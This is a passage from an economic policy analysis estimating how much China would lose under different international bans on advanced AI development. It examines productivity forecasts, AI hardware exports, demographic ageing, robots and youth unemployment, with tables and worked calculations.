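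Lu's own estimate, that AI added 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 2026, mainly measures spending on AI and exports of AI hardware rather than productivity gains from using AI. In 财新网's *AI对经济的双维影响* (2026), Luo Zhiheng warns against mixing the two, because investment can surge and then collapse before AI has made anyone much more productive.

### Why the numbers differ, and who likes high ones

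After the 3.5-point figure is corrected, the forecasts still differ by a factor of about 40. Comparing Acemoglu with Aghion and Bunel shows that assumptions about exposure, profitability and the labour saved on each task together explain a factor of about ten. The rest comes largely from differences in what the forecasters count. PwC, for example, attributed a little over half of the worldwide gain it forecast to productivity and the remainder to consumers buying more because AI had improved the products, an effect the task formula leaves out.

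Forecasters also treat the baseline differently. Goldman Sachs lowers the estimates in its worldwide forecast because ordinary growth forecasts already include some technological progress, and adding AI would count part of that progress twice. Forecasters who skip this adjustment get a larger number.

Many of those who publish high figures would benefit if people believed them. PwC and Accenture sell advice on adopting AI. Investment banks earn fees when AI companies issue shares and when clients trade them. Morgan Stanley's *AI in China* (2025) told investors that Chinese AI spending could return 52% on capital by 2030, and a later report from the bank described China as "rewriting the rules of the game". Officials who run AI Plus also have reason to welcome high figures.

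That does not make the forecasts wrong, and banks do not always forecast large gains. Economists at ANZ, an Australian bank, said one or two breakthroughs were not enough to raise their forecast for China. But PwC's 26% deserves little weight. If the gain were spread evenly over the years, AI would have supplied nearly a third of China's growth between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to believe when few firms used generative AI before 2023. PwC has not become more cautious since. *AI could boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) forecasts a worldwide gain by 2035 about as large as the 14% PwC once expected by 2030.

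### What has happened in Chinese companies so far

China's national statistics cannot show whether AI is raising productivity yet. Yang Rudai, an economist at Peking University, wrote in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that output per worker grew by 6.0% a year from 2021 to 2025, 0.6 points faster than GDP. He takes this as a sign that innovation and efficiency are contributing more to growth. But output per worker grows faster than output whenever the number of workers falls, so the 0.6-point gap reflects a shrinking workforce and doesn't measure AI's effect.

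Evidence from single firms is more direct but narrower. One of the coding studies in the BIS bulletin is a field experiment at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. In 2023 the company gave some of its programmers an AI coding assistant, and they produced over 50% more code, though the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and AI is likely to help programmers at a leading technology company more than it helps most other workers.

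Yang's account of ordinary firms is mixed. He says AI has reduced defects and downtime in factories but gives no figures. In a survey he cites of nearly 130 Chinese entrepreneurs, almost 70% named cutting costs and raising efficiency as AI's greatest value. Such answers reflect what managers hope for or notice. A reliable estimate would require comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. Well-run companies tend to adopt new technology first, so in a simple comparison, gains from good management would look like gains from AI.

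Yang also explains why gains on single tasks might not show up in a firm's results for years. A company must first pay to reorganise its work, train people and clean up its data. Small firms can now use a general model cheaply but often cannot rebuild their production around it. At the national level, efficient firms need to take over workers and capital from inefficient ones, and Yang complains that local governments protect "zombie" companies that should close.

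This evidence fits the forecasts of a few tenths of a point better than the high ones, but it cannot rule out 0.8 points a year by the 2030s, since past technologies also spread slowly at first. Goldman Sachs notes that the electric motor and the personal computer showed up in economic data only when about half of the businesses they affected had adopted them.

### If AI speeds up research

The forecasts in the table treat AI as a tool for doing existing work more cheaply. They make little or no allowance for AI that can solve major open problems in mathematics, as AI systems did in 2026. Goldman Sachs called predictions of superintelligence "very premature", citing the well-documented limitations of the models of the time. Its assumption that AI would mainly take over easy but time-consuming tasks now looks out of date.

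Research matters more than other work because its benefits spread beyond the firm that pays for it. A better battery or a new drug permanently raises output wherever people use it, whereas processing an insurance claim more cheaply saves money only on that claim. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Aghion said his estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth was a lower bound. He said new ideas produced with AI could add at least another 0.4 points (陈, 2026, *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*).

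Some technologists expect far more. Peng describes sharing a platform with a speaker who expected AI to add 10 to 20 points to growth, and cites forecasts that the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year. Their case depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, *R* grows slowly, so technology does too. If AI does the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come faster and growth explodes. If β is larger, progress speeds up at first and then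 slows down.

Nobody knows which exponent is larger. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a December 2025 workshop, concludes that either could be. It also stresses bottlenecks. Suppose thinking takes 40% of the time in a drug project, and laboratory work, trials and approval take the other 60%. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish the project only 1.7 times as fast. Mathematics has almost no such bottleneck because a computer can check a proof, so AI may transform medicine or manufacturing later than its success in mathematics suggests.

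Barhoumi and colleagues add that real interest rates gave little sign that investors expected explosive growth. If people thought they would soon be much richer, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise rates. The argument was reasonable at the time, but it predates most of 2026's results.

Explosive growth still seems unlikely within ten years, because factories, power plants and laboratories take time to build. But even a small chance of it would add more to expected GDP than the ordinary forecasts do. If AI-driven research added five percentage points a year to China's growth for a decade, the economy would end up 63% larger than otherwise. A hypothetical 10% chance of that would raise expected GDP by 6.3%, nearly twice the IMF's high case.

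China might not get its full share of the gains from AI. Barhoumi and colleagues expect advanced economies to capture more of them, whether AI spreads slowly or fast. If American laboratories built self-improving AI first and kept it closed, China could gain from cheaper imports and published discoveries but fall behind in income and power. It would then give up less under a ban than the technology's full potential suggests. The gains also come from the same capabilities that advocates of a ban think could kill everyone, so China could not count on the gains without also facing that risk.

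### How much would survive a narrow ban

A narrow ban would roughly fix one term of the task formula, the share of tasks exposed to AI, because general models would stop learning to do new kinds of work. Another term, the share worth automating, could keep growing as firms reorganised and models became cheaper to run. Chips would continue to improve under a narrow ban, and Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain leading models has already dropped by more than 99%.

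The forecasts can be sorted by how much they depend on better AI than the models of 2026. The shares below are rough judgements of that dependence for each forecast as published, whether or not the forecast is credible.

| Forecast | Share kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, rescaled | Nearly all | Few tasks, all within reach of existing AI |
| Cerutti and colleagues | 90–100% | Gains come from adopting generative AI as of 2025 |
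| Goldman Sachs, to 2030 | Nearly all | Adoption is the main limit |
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | 80–90% | Later adopters may need more reliable agents |
| Soochow's 3.5, read as a ten-year total | 80–90% | Xing bases it on quick adoption of cheap open models |
| CICC, to 2035 | 70–90% | Larger gains leave more room for better models |
| Oxford Economics, to 2050 | 70–90% | Long horizon |
| PwC and Accenture, 2017 | Perhaps 80–90% | Made before generative AI; PwC's ends in 2030 |
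| Aghion's 1.08 points (not specific to China) | About 75% | Most of the 0.68 from tasks, perhaps half of the 0.4 from ideas |
| Growth of 20% a year | Under 10% | Needs AI that improves itself |

The estimate that China would keep half of the research gain is a guess. Existing models would keep helping scientists, and more chips would let more copies run at once. But China could use only its own models and whatever others had published, and the most capable research systems might be American and closed.

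These high shares partly reflect the forecasters' caution. A forecast that holds AI at its 2025 level fits China under a narrow ban better than China without one. The no-ban baseline should assume that AI improves. Suppose that by the late 2030s better models would raise the exposed share of Chinese tasks from 37% to 50%, and the labour saved on each exposed task from 40% to 50%. With the other inputs unchanged, existing models would supply (0.37 × 0.40) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50), or about 59% of the gain. On these hypothetical numbers, China would lose about two-fifths of its gains from AI while keeping nearly all the gains the IMF forecast.

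Yang would probably expect a smaller loss. He argues in *Qiushi* that AI's economic value will depend less over time on how fast capabilities improve and more on how well firms turn them into productivity. He was not writing about a ban, but if he is right, China could still work on its biggest obstacles under one. However, he also says that technology limits how much productivity can grow, and that AI for the physical world is still mostly at the pilot stage, partly because the technology isn't good enough. Factories, farms and building sites employ half of China's workers, and a ban on more capable general models could delay useful AI at many of these workplaces.

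The loss would also come late. If adoption in China has only just passed 30% by 2030, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, most Chinese firms will spend the next few years learning to use models that already exist. A five-year narrow ban might cost China only a few tenths of a percent of GDP in ordinary productivity. The cost would grow through the 2030s as firms ran out of new uses for the old models.

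## Growth from building AI: China's exports of servers, chips and components

China also earns money from AI by selling hardware to companies that build data centres around the world. A ban could cut this income within months. If a limit on computing capacity led American companies to cancel server orders, Chinese factories would lose those sales at once, even if AI use in China did not change. Exports of AI-related goods, defined neither very broadly nor very narrowly, contribute about 2.3% of China's GDP, and perhaps half of that depends on data centres.

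### What China sells

China makes servers, chips, cooling systems and batteries for the worldwide build-out of AI, according to the American investment company Vanguard (2026). Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade* (2026) reports that China has 18% of world trade in such goods, ahead of Taiwan with 12%. Most of the demand is foreign. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did.

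China's exports rose 17.6% to 25.99 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026 (Global Times, *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026*, 2026). Exports of integrated circuits rose 101.9% and those of memory components 132.5% (People's Daily, *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports*, 2026). In October alone, China exported $39.59 billion of chips, 137.1% more than a year earlier. That was nearly a tenth of the month's total exports of $412.33 billion (Yicai, *Tech Boom Helps China's Trade Jump 38% in October*, 2026).

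Analysts disagree widely about which goods count as AI-related. The Chinese brokerage Citic Securities counts chips, chipmaking equipment and servers, which made up 7.2% of China's exports in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *AI engine* (2026). Trivium China's *An AI export boom is masking China's domestic economic weakness* (2026) puts the share at 15%. Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026) also includes power equipment and consumer electronics, and puts it at 20.3% for 2025. Much of what the wider definitions include would sell without data centres, because phones and laptops need memory chips too.

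### How much growth the boom has added

The highest estimate attributes more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 to AI, directly or indirectly. It comes from *AI now a key driver of growth* by Shearing (2026), chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics. He works from the production side of GDP, which adds up what each industry produces, and concedes that it is difficult to be precise.

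The economy grew 0.9% between the first and second quarters, so on this estimate AI added at least 0.45 percentage points in three months. But the share looks large partly because the rest of the economy was weak. If, for example, AI added 0.5 points, other growing industries added 0.7 and construction subtracted 0.3, AI would account for more than half of net growth but only about 42% of the gains before subtracting construction's decline. Calcalist's *The AI boom is giving China's economy a powerful new boost* (2026) also describes the estimate as covering the whole information technology sector, which includes a lot of ordinary software.

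In Yicai, Lu Zhe of Soochow Securities uses two methods and gets about the same number of points for a whole year. One adds up AI investment and AI-related trade, as some American institutions do, and gives 0.3 points in both 2025 and 2026. The other also counts suppliers, using input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. It gives about 0.4 points for 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026, provided the core AI industry grows by 20% to 30%.

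In *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, a Rhodium Group study, Tian, Wright and Feng (2026) put China's AI software, AI infrastructure and investment in AI chips at 1,264 billion yuan in 2025, or 0.9% of GDP, up from 790 billion in 2023. This increase implies a lower estimate of AI's contribution to growth, at less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Infrastructure and chip investment make up only 472 billion yuan of the total, so foreign demand probably matters more to China's growth than its own data centres do.

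Citi estimates that AI-related goods added 6.8 percentage points to export growth in the first five months of 2026, after sales of these goods rose 34.8%. Caixin Global's *AI Hardware Demand Singlehandedly Drives Asian Export Growth* (2026) reports a similar effect for the first quarter, when exports grew 17.1%, or 9.8% without AI products. The contribution to GDP is smaller because exports are only about 21% of China's GDP, according to Haver Analytics' *Economic Letter from Asia* (2026). Citi's 6.8 points therefore come to about 1.4 points of GDP before subtracting imported parts and about 1.0 afterwards. Calcalist gives 1.1 points for January to April, compared with 0.4 for the whole of 2025.

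Soochow's estimates are lower mainly because they refer to real growth, which leaves out price changes, and the prices of chips have soared.

### From export sales to GDP

The contribution to growth measures how much the boom has recently added to GDP. To see what a ban could take away, Beijing needs to know how much AI exports now contribute to GDP in total.

Lu reports that China exported 1.5 trillion yuan of AI-related products in the first four months of 2026, up 37% from a year earlier. Some of that money went straight back out of the country to pay for foreign chips and parts. ITIF's *Foreign Produced Content of Chinese Exports* (2022) cites OECD figures that put the foreign share of China's electronics exports at 27.1%, which leaves about 73% for China. GDP for January to September was 107.11 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).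 On a yearly basis:

- AI-related exports: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 trillion yuan
- Value added in China: 4.5 × 0.73 ≈ 3.3 trillion yuan
- GDP: 107.11 × 12 ÷ 9 ≈ 142.8 trillion yuan
- Share of GDP: 3.3 ÷ 142.8 ≈ 2.3%

The 73% is the least reliable number here. It predates the AI boom and covers all electronics, whereas an AI server may contain imported graphics chips and memory worth more than all its other parts. Exports to rich countries also have less Chinese content than exports to poor ones, 68% compared with 72% across all goods, according to *From Made in China to Made by China*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI research centre. But Chinese manufacturers have been replacing foreign parts with domestic ones.

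The table repeats the calculation for lower domestic shares and for other definitions of AI-related goods. The Citic and Caixin rows multiply each source's first-quarter share by China's total annual exports, which would be about 31.2 trillion yuan at the pace of the first ten months.

| AI-related exports | Per year | 40% domestic | 55% domestic | 73% domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citic's definition, 7.2% of exports | 2.2 trillion yuan | 0.6% of GDP | 0.9% | 1.1% |
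| Lu's figure | 4.5 trillion yuan | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Caixin's definition, 22% of exports | 6.9 trillion yuan | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.5% |

With Lu's figure, every ten percentage points of domestic share are worth about 0.3% of GDP. The choice of definition matters more because it can triple the result.

Lu's annualized figure for AI-related exports is probably out of date, because China's monthly chip exports rose 27% between April and October. If the other goods he counts have grown as fast, AI-related exports are now about 5.7 trillion yuan a year and contribute about 2.9% of GDP.

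### Prices and imports

The value of China's chip exports has grown mostly because prices have risen. Chinese factories made 25.4% more chips in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Citi, but the number sold abroad has grown much more slowly. BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) reports that the value of chip exports rose 120% in June 2026, while the number of chips rose 5.1%. The average price therefore more than doubled. Some of that increase may reflect a shift towards better chips, but memory has certainly become more expensive. The Star cites a forecast that world memory prices would rise 40% to 50% in the first quarter and another 20% in the second.

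Higher prices bring real income to Chinese companies and their workers, and a ban would probably end the high prices. Factories could then lose a large part of their revenue even if they shipped nearly as many chips as before.

Cheaper chips would have an upside for China as a whole, because it buys more chips abroad than it sells. BOFIT puts chip imports at $362 billion for January to July, up 58%. That is about $52 billion a month, compared with exports of nearly $40 billion even in October. Standard Chartered, a British bank, found that China was the largest supplier of AI-related goods in 2025 but a net importer of advanced chips, according to Index.vn's *AI reshapes China's trade outlook*. If all chip prices fell by the same percentage, Chinese phone and car makers would save more than Chinese chip exporters lost. The net saving would be smaller if export prices fell more than import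 prices, which is possible because export prices rose faster in most of the first four months, according to Yicai's *China's Trade Growth Is Riding the Global AI Wave*.

Imports have also risen almost as much as exports. Based on growth rates for the first ten months, exports rose by about 3.9 trillion yuan and imports by 3.6 trillion, so the trade surplus grew by only 0.3 trillion. Higher oil prices explain part of the rise in imports, but chips and computers accounted for almost half of it in the first four months. Some of the imported chips went into Chinese data centres. In calculating GDP, spending on these chips is counted as investment and then subtracted as imports, so China would lose almost no current GDP if it stopped buying them.

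### Doubts about China's growth statistics

Several research groups think China's economy is growing more slowly than the government reports. The official rate for the second quarter of 2026 was 4.3%, while BOFIT's alternative calculation gives 3.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 4.7%. Capital Economics' activity measure was 3.2% in May. BOFIT's *Slight rise in China's official 3Q growth figure* (2026) puts third-quarter growth more than a percentage point below the official 4.5%.

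The official numbers are least consistent on investment. Monthly data show fixed investment falling by about 5.3% in the first half of 2026, yet in the GDP accounts investment added 1.5 points to second-quarter growth. BOFIT suspects that the investment figure in the accounts includes unsold goods piling up in warehouses. Rhodium Group noticed the same conflict a year earlier. Its *China's Economy* (2025) estimates growth of 2.5% to 3.0% for 2025, when the official rate was about 5%, and concludes that real GDP is around 11% below the official level.

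If Rhodium's lower estimate of China's GDP is right, AI-related exports supply about 2.6% of GDP instead of 2.3%. The change is small because only the GDP figure changes. Export figures are more trustworthy than investment figures because importing countries keep their own records.

The doubts matter more for how much Beijing relies on the boom. AI's half a percentage point contribution is about a ninth of growth at the official second-quarter rate and about a sixth at BOFIT's. Rhodium estimates that net exports of all kinds supplied more than half of China's growth in 2025. Losing export orders would be harder for the government with the economy growing at 3% than at 4.5%.

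### What each version of a ban would cost

Only goods that end up in AI data centres are at direct risk. Nobody seems to have measured their share of Lu's basket. If it is half, about 1.15% of China's GDP depends on the build-out.

Under the narrow ban, companies could still build as many data centres as they liked. They would have no use for giant training clusters, but would need more machines to run existing models as the use of AI spread. However, much of today's spending is a bet on future models. Orders could fall by half if investors gave up that bet, though they might hardly fall if wider use of existing models made up for the lost spending.

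The MIRI draft would hurt exporters much more than its wording suggests. It allows governments to limit chip output to what is needed for replacement and modest growth, but most chips sold today add to the stock. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and a fifth of it wears out annually. For every 100 chips in use at the start of a year, manufacturers would sell 120. Under a cap that allowed 20 replacements and 10% growth, they would sell 30, a fall of 75%. If capacity were growing by 50% a year, the fall would be 57%. Demand for the memory, circuit boards and cooling equipment used with the chips would fall similarly, even though the draft does not restrict those goods.

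China exports few of the advanced AI chips that the draft regulates, so it would mostly lose sales of these accompanying parts. Beijing could not protect those sales by getting its own chip plants approved quickly, because the orders depend on what gets built in Texas or Malaysia.

Under the strict ban, new AI servers would disappear from world trade, and only spare parts for existing data centres would remain.

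| | Fall in data-centre orders | Loss of yearly GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 0–50% | 0–0.6% (up to 0.8 trillion yuan) |
| MIRI draft | 57–75% | 0.7–0.9% (0.9 to 1.2 trillion yuan) |
| Strict ban | Nearly 100% | About 1.2% (1.6 trillion yuan) |

These are first-year losses, calculated with a domestic share of 73%. At 40%, they would be little more than half as large. They leave out the effect of changing chip prices and spending cuts by laid-off workers and struggling suppliers.

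### If the boom ends anyway

China may lose some of these exports even without a ban, so the no-ban baseline has to allow for that. Analysts at Macquarie, an Australian bank, expect China's export growth to slow from the first quarter of 2027 and say the outlook depends on how long the AI boom lasts (The Straits Times, *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports*, 2026). CICC thinks the growth in export prices may have peaked. Trivium China notes that a handful of very large technology companies do most of the world's AI investing, so investment could fall if a few boards changed their minds. Haver Analytics suggests that some of the 2026 sales may be orders that importers placed early to avoid new tariffs.

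Export growth has slowed, but exports in October were still 35.2% higher than a year earlier. If there is an even chance that data-centre orders will halve by 2028 without a ban, the expected loss from the MIRI draft's cap falls from 0.9% of GDP to about 0.6%. The cap is a quarter of today's orders, so it would remove a further quarter of today's orders if they halve and three-quarters if they stay at today's level, an average of half.

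If demand for AI hardware would instead double by 2030 without a ban, China would also give up those extra sales, and the loss would be more than twice the first-year figure.

### One bad year or a lasting loss

A fall in exports lowers the growth rate once. AsiaOne's *China's Q3 GDP growth set to pick up as exports power ahead* (2026) reports a Reuters poll in which economists expected growth of 4.4% in 2027. If the MIRI draft took effect at the start of that year and reduced GDP by 0.9%, growth would drop to about 3.5%. BOFIT already expects around 3.5%, so its forecast would presumably fall to about 2.6%. Growth could return to its former rate in 2028, but GDP would be lower than it would have been without the ban.

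How long GDP stayed lower would depend on what the workers and factories did next. A plant that makes circuit boards for servers can make them for cars, usually at a lower profit. If the workers and equipment eventually produced 70% as much value in other uses, a loss of 0.9% of GDP would shrink to under 0.3%. Companies would also have to write off equipment that can only make AI hardware, a balance-sheet loss separate from the lost GDP.

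The shift would probably be slow, because Chinese consumers are not buying much. Retail sales of goods grew only 1.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and the property slump continues. Exporters would therefore have to find other foreign customers while the European Union is already asking for more trade barriers. Beijing could borrow and spend to fill the 1.2 trillion yuan gap, but that is more than twice the 550 billion yuan in unused local-government debt quotas it released in October to support the economy.

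### Which firms and regions would pay

Electronics exporters would lose sales first, and some of them are foreign-owned. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi, so part of the lost profit would belong to South Korean shareholders. Foreign-invested firms in China rely heavily on imported inputs, and more than half of their exports are still processing trade, in which a factory assembles imported parts and ships the product abroad. Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, power equipment and cooling systems keep more of each sale at home, so each order they lost would reduce China's GDP by more. Battery makers are better protected because electric cars and power grids also use their products.

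Calcalist reports that Goldman Sachs has counted more than 3,000 Chinese companies in the AI supply chain, but they employ relatively few people for so many companies. In a survey by Tian and colleagues, the median listed chip company had 830 employees and the median cement company had 20,174, though the chip companies paid three times as much. A slump in AI hardware would put far fewer people out of work than the property crash did, and many of those laid off would be skilled engineers whom other manufacturers want.

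There is little evidence on how the AI boom has affected different regions of China. KPMG's *China Economic Monitor Q3 2026* (2026) finds that larger and richer cities are outperforming smaller ones, and Citi reports that property markets have improved in some of the biggest cities where AI companies are expanding. Guangdong and Jiangsu, the coastal provinces with the largest electronics industries, would probably lose the most output under a ban. Both are rich enough to absorb a bad year better than the inland provinces, which have gained little from the boom.

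## AI and robots as a response to an ageing workforce

China's working-age population is shrinking by about 0.8% a year, and the government wants machines to make up for some of the lost labour. A ban would hardly affect the factory robots that already do this. It would delay humanoid and care robots, which will probably matter little before the mid-2030s but could matter a great deal in the 2040s, so how much China would lose depends heavily on how long the ban lasts.

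### How fast the workforce is shrinking

China recorded 7.9 million births in 2025, the fewest since records began in the 1950s and just over half the 14.7 million of 2019, according to BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). The population aged 16 to 59, the official working age, fell by 6.6 million to 851 million, while the number of people over 60 rose by 13 million to 323 million.

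China's workforce is shrinking because people are retiring. Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now* notes that from 1962 China had more than 20 million births a year for over a decade, and those people are now reaching 60. The collapse in births has not yet reduced the number of workers. Children born in 2025 will turn 16 in 2041, so nearly everyone who could work in China before then is already alive.

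Rhodium Group expects China's population to fall by nearly 60 million between 2026 and 2035. The country had 4.4 working people for each elderly person in 2024 and would have 2.8 in 2035. Harvard International Review's *Beijing Welcomes Its New Robot Coworkers* puts the fall in the working-age population at about 260 million by 2050, or around 10 million a year. The 2050 figures could get worse if births fall short of the United Nations projections that many forecasters use. BOFIT points out that the UN expected 8.7 million births in 2025 and more than 8 million a year until the late 2040s.

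### What has to make up the difference

The basic sum is simple:

growth in output = growth in the number of workers + growth in output per worker

With 0.8% fewer workers each year, output per worker must rise by 0.8% for the economy just to stay the same size. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing needs average growth of 4.2% to meet its goals for 2035, which would require output per worker to grow by about 5.0%. The official figure for 2021 to 2025 was 6.0%, though the doubts about China's GDP statistics apply to it too.

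Part of the gap could close without any gain in productivity. If 65% of working-age people have or want a job, raising that share by half a percentage point a year, to about 70% after ten years, would keep the workforce constant.

Losing 0.8% of workers a year also cuts output by less than 0.8% at first, because their machines and buildings remain. If labour makes up 56% of costs, as in Acemoglu's calculation for the United States, the immediate loss of output is 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.45 percentage points a year. The better-documented forecasts have AI adding 0.1 to 0.8 points to Chinese growth, so it might offset between about a quarter of this loss and nearly twice the loss. China would keep most of those gains under a narrow ban.

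Ageing is therefore much more likely to slow China's growth than to shrink its economy. Bert Hofman, a former World Bank director for China, cites projections in which productivity gains outpace the decline in workers until the 2070s (McCarthy, *China has another solution to its shrinking population*). But Barclays, a British bank, expects productivity gains to offset only a small share of the loss by 2035. Hofman's view fits the record better, because even if China's true growth rate is only 3%, output per worker is rising several times as fast as the workforce is shrinking.

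### Factory robots

Ageing encourages automation by making workers scarcer, which raises wages. Suppose a robot costs 300,000 yuan, lasts eight years and needs 20,000 yuan of upkeep a year, which averages 57,500 yuan a year. A factory that can hire someone to do the same work for 50,000 yuan a year will not buy the robot, but it will if a shortage of workers pushes the wage to 70,000 yuan.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that faster-ageing countries adopted more industrial robots and developed more automation technology. The effect was strongest in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had many tasks a machine could do. However, China's robot boom also owes a good deal to an industrial policy from 2015, and McCarthy doubts that population was the main reason for that policy.

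Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Electronics makers installed the most, followed by car makers and metal and machinery firms, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The IFR's latest figure for robots in use in China is 2,027,000 for 2024, about 4.5 times as many as in Japan (*China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025).

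The IFR expects installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. If that pace continued to 2035, Chinese factories would install 4.7 to 6.2 million robots over ten years. Perhaps 2.3 million of these would replace worn-out robots, leaving 2.4 to 3.9 million extra. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot in the United States displaced about three workers. At that rate, the extra robots would do the work of roughly 7 to 12 million people.

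Industrial robots do not need a frontier model. Most repeat programmed movements in a controlled space, and those with machine vision use small specialised models. The MIRI draft explicitly encourages industrial automation. Better AI would help somewhat. The IFR says AI makes robots easier to program and opens up new uses, but existing models can already write much of the code.

### Humanoid robots and the 60% estimate

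Barclays estimates that humanoid robots could offset as much as 60% of the fall in China's workforce by 2035, according to The Star's *Barclays says robots may offset 60% of China’s population slump*. Humanoids have a roughly human shape and can in principle use tools and spaces designed for people. The estimate does not cover other robots, though it is often taken to.

Barclays assumes that 65% of working-age people stay in the workforce, which would then shrink by 37 million in a decade. It compares this decline with an "optimistic" stock of 24 million humanoids. To offset 60% of the decline, or 22 million workers, each humanoid would have to do about nine-tenths of a worker's job. Barclays calls this offset an upper bound and says it depends on exponential progress in both the technology and its deployment.

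Having 24 million humanoid robots by 2035 looks very unlikely, because the machines are mostly still in trials. More than 140 Chinese companies are developing humanoids, McCarthy reports, and some have piloted them on assembly lines and in warehouses. The developers admit that their robots are not yet as productive as people in jobs such as sorting and quality inspection. Robots can also work nights, which would help them catch up over a full day.

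Even the upper bound is not enormous in money terms. The extra 22 million workers would be about 3.4% of a workforce of 650 million. With labour at 56% of costs, they would raise GDP by about 1.9% in 2035, before subtracting the cost of building and maintaining the robots. With a quarter as many humanoids, the gain would be about 0.5%.

A ban would put much of this gain off, though perhaps less of it than one would expect. A household or factory humanoid has to cope with objects and instructions that it has not met before, and developers hope that better general models will provide that ability. But the models that control robots can be fairly small. Training one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of video and movement data would take about:

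6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, this run would be legal if Chinese and American inspectors both approved it. A run above 10^24 FLOP would need the kind of exemption the draft allows for self-driving vehicles. The restrictions on research into better training methods would probably slow the development of humanoids more than the compute limit would. Chips could also run short. If each humanoid carried a tenth of an H100-equivalent, 24 million of them would need 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and a cap on chip production might not allow that many.

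### Software for office work

Chinese firms could keep using existing AI agents that handle invoices, customer queries or computer code. But a ban would obstruct the continual learning that the agents would need to fully replace office staff.

AI that automates office work is the least urgent of the three technologies for an ageing China. The country's labour shortages are mostly in factories and care, while its unemployed graduates are looking for office jobs.

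| | Narrow ban | MIRI draft | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept; chips for new vision systems could run short |
| Humanoid and care robots | Delayed, unless their models count as specialised | Delayed; small models possible with joint approval | Delayed, with no new AI chips to run them |
| Office agents | Existing ones kept and improved cheaply | Existing ones kept | Kept until the servers wear out |

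### Care for the old

Eldercare may be the area where an ageing China needs the most help, and it is also the hardest to automate. People over 60 make up 23% of the population, and the UN projects that they will make up more than half by 2100. Because of the one-child policy, many couples will have four elderly parents to look after and no siblings to share the work.

Government guidelines call for humanoid carers, exoskeletons, "muscle suits" that help weak limbs move, and brain-computer interfaces. State media often describe robots that would look after people around the clock. There is little published evidence on how well these machines work in Chinese homes.

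Japan has more experience with robots in care homes. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied its nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), using regional differences in subsidies to isolate the effect of robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots made the job easier but did not replace workers. If the same happened in Chinese care homes, robots would improve care without freeing many workers for other industries.

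People could do most of the care work instead of robots. If one in ten people over 60 needs daily help and one carer can look after four of them, China would need about 8 million carers, or 1% of its working-age population. Growth in the number of old people would add about 325,000 a year. The real need could be several times larger, but paying carers would probably be harder than finding them. Care jobs are physically hard, and local governments are short of money.

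The effect of a ban on elder care would depend on when it ended. People usually need the most care after 80, and the large generation born from 1962 will start turning 80 in 2042. If a ban began in 2027 and lasted five years, developers would still have a decade to build care robots before 2042. A ban lasting until 2050 would leave China without them through most of the 2040s, when the workforce will also be shrinking faster than it is now.

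### Too few jobs for the young

China has a shortage of some kinds of workers and a surplus of others. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who are not students reached 18.9% in August 2026, matching the highest rate since the statistics bureau adopted its current method, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). The rate is always high in August because new graduates start looking for work. By October it had dropped to 17.2%, compared with 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, according to 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

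AI could worsen youth unemployment in China. In *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, Zang argues that factories cannot fill low- and mid-skilled jobs while educated young people compete for too few office jobs, and that automation removes many of the entry-level jobs graduates used to take. Zang thinks social stability would be threatened if youth unemployment stayed above 20%, especially if protests also grew. A government that fears this might welcome a reason to slow AI development.

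Official statements have become more cautious during 2026. In March, ministers stressed the jobs AI would create, including jobs for the year's 12.7 million university graduates, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *China Positions AI As Economic Lifeline To Create Jobs Amid Aging Workforce* (2026). The labour economist Cai Fang was already warning that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation".

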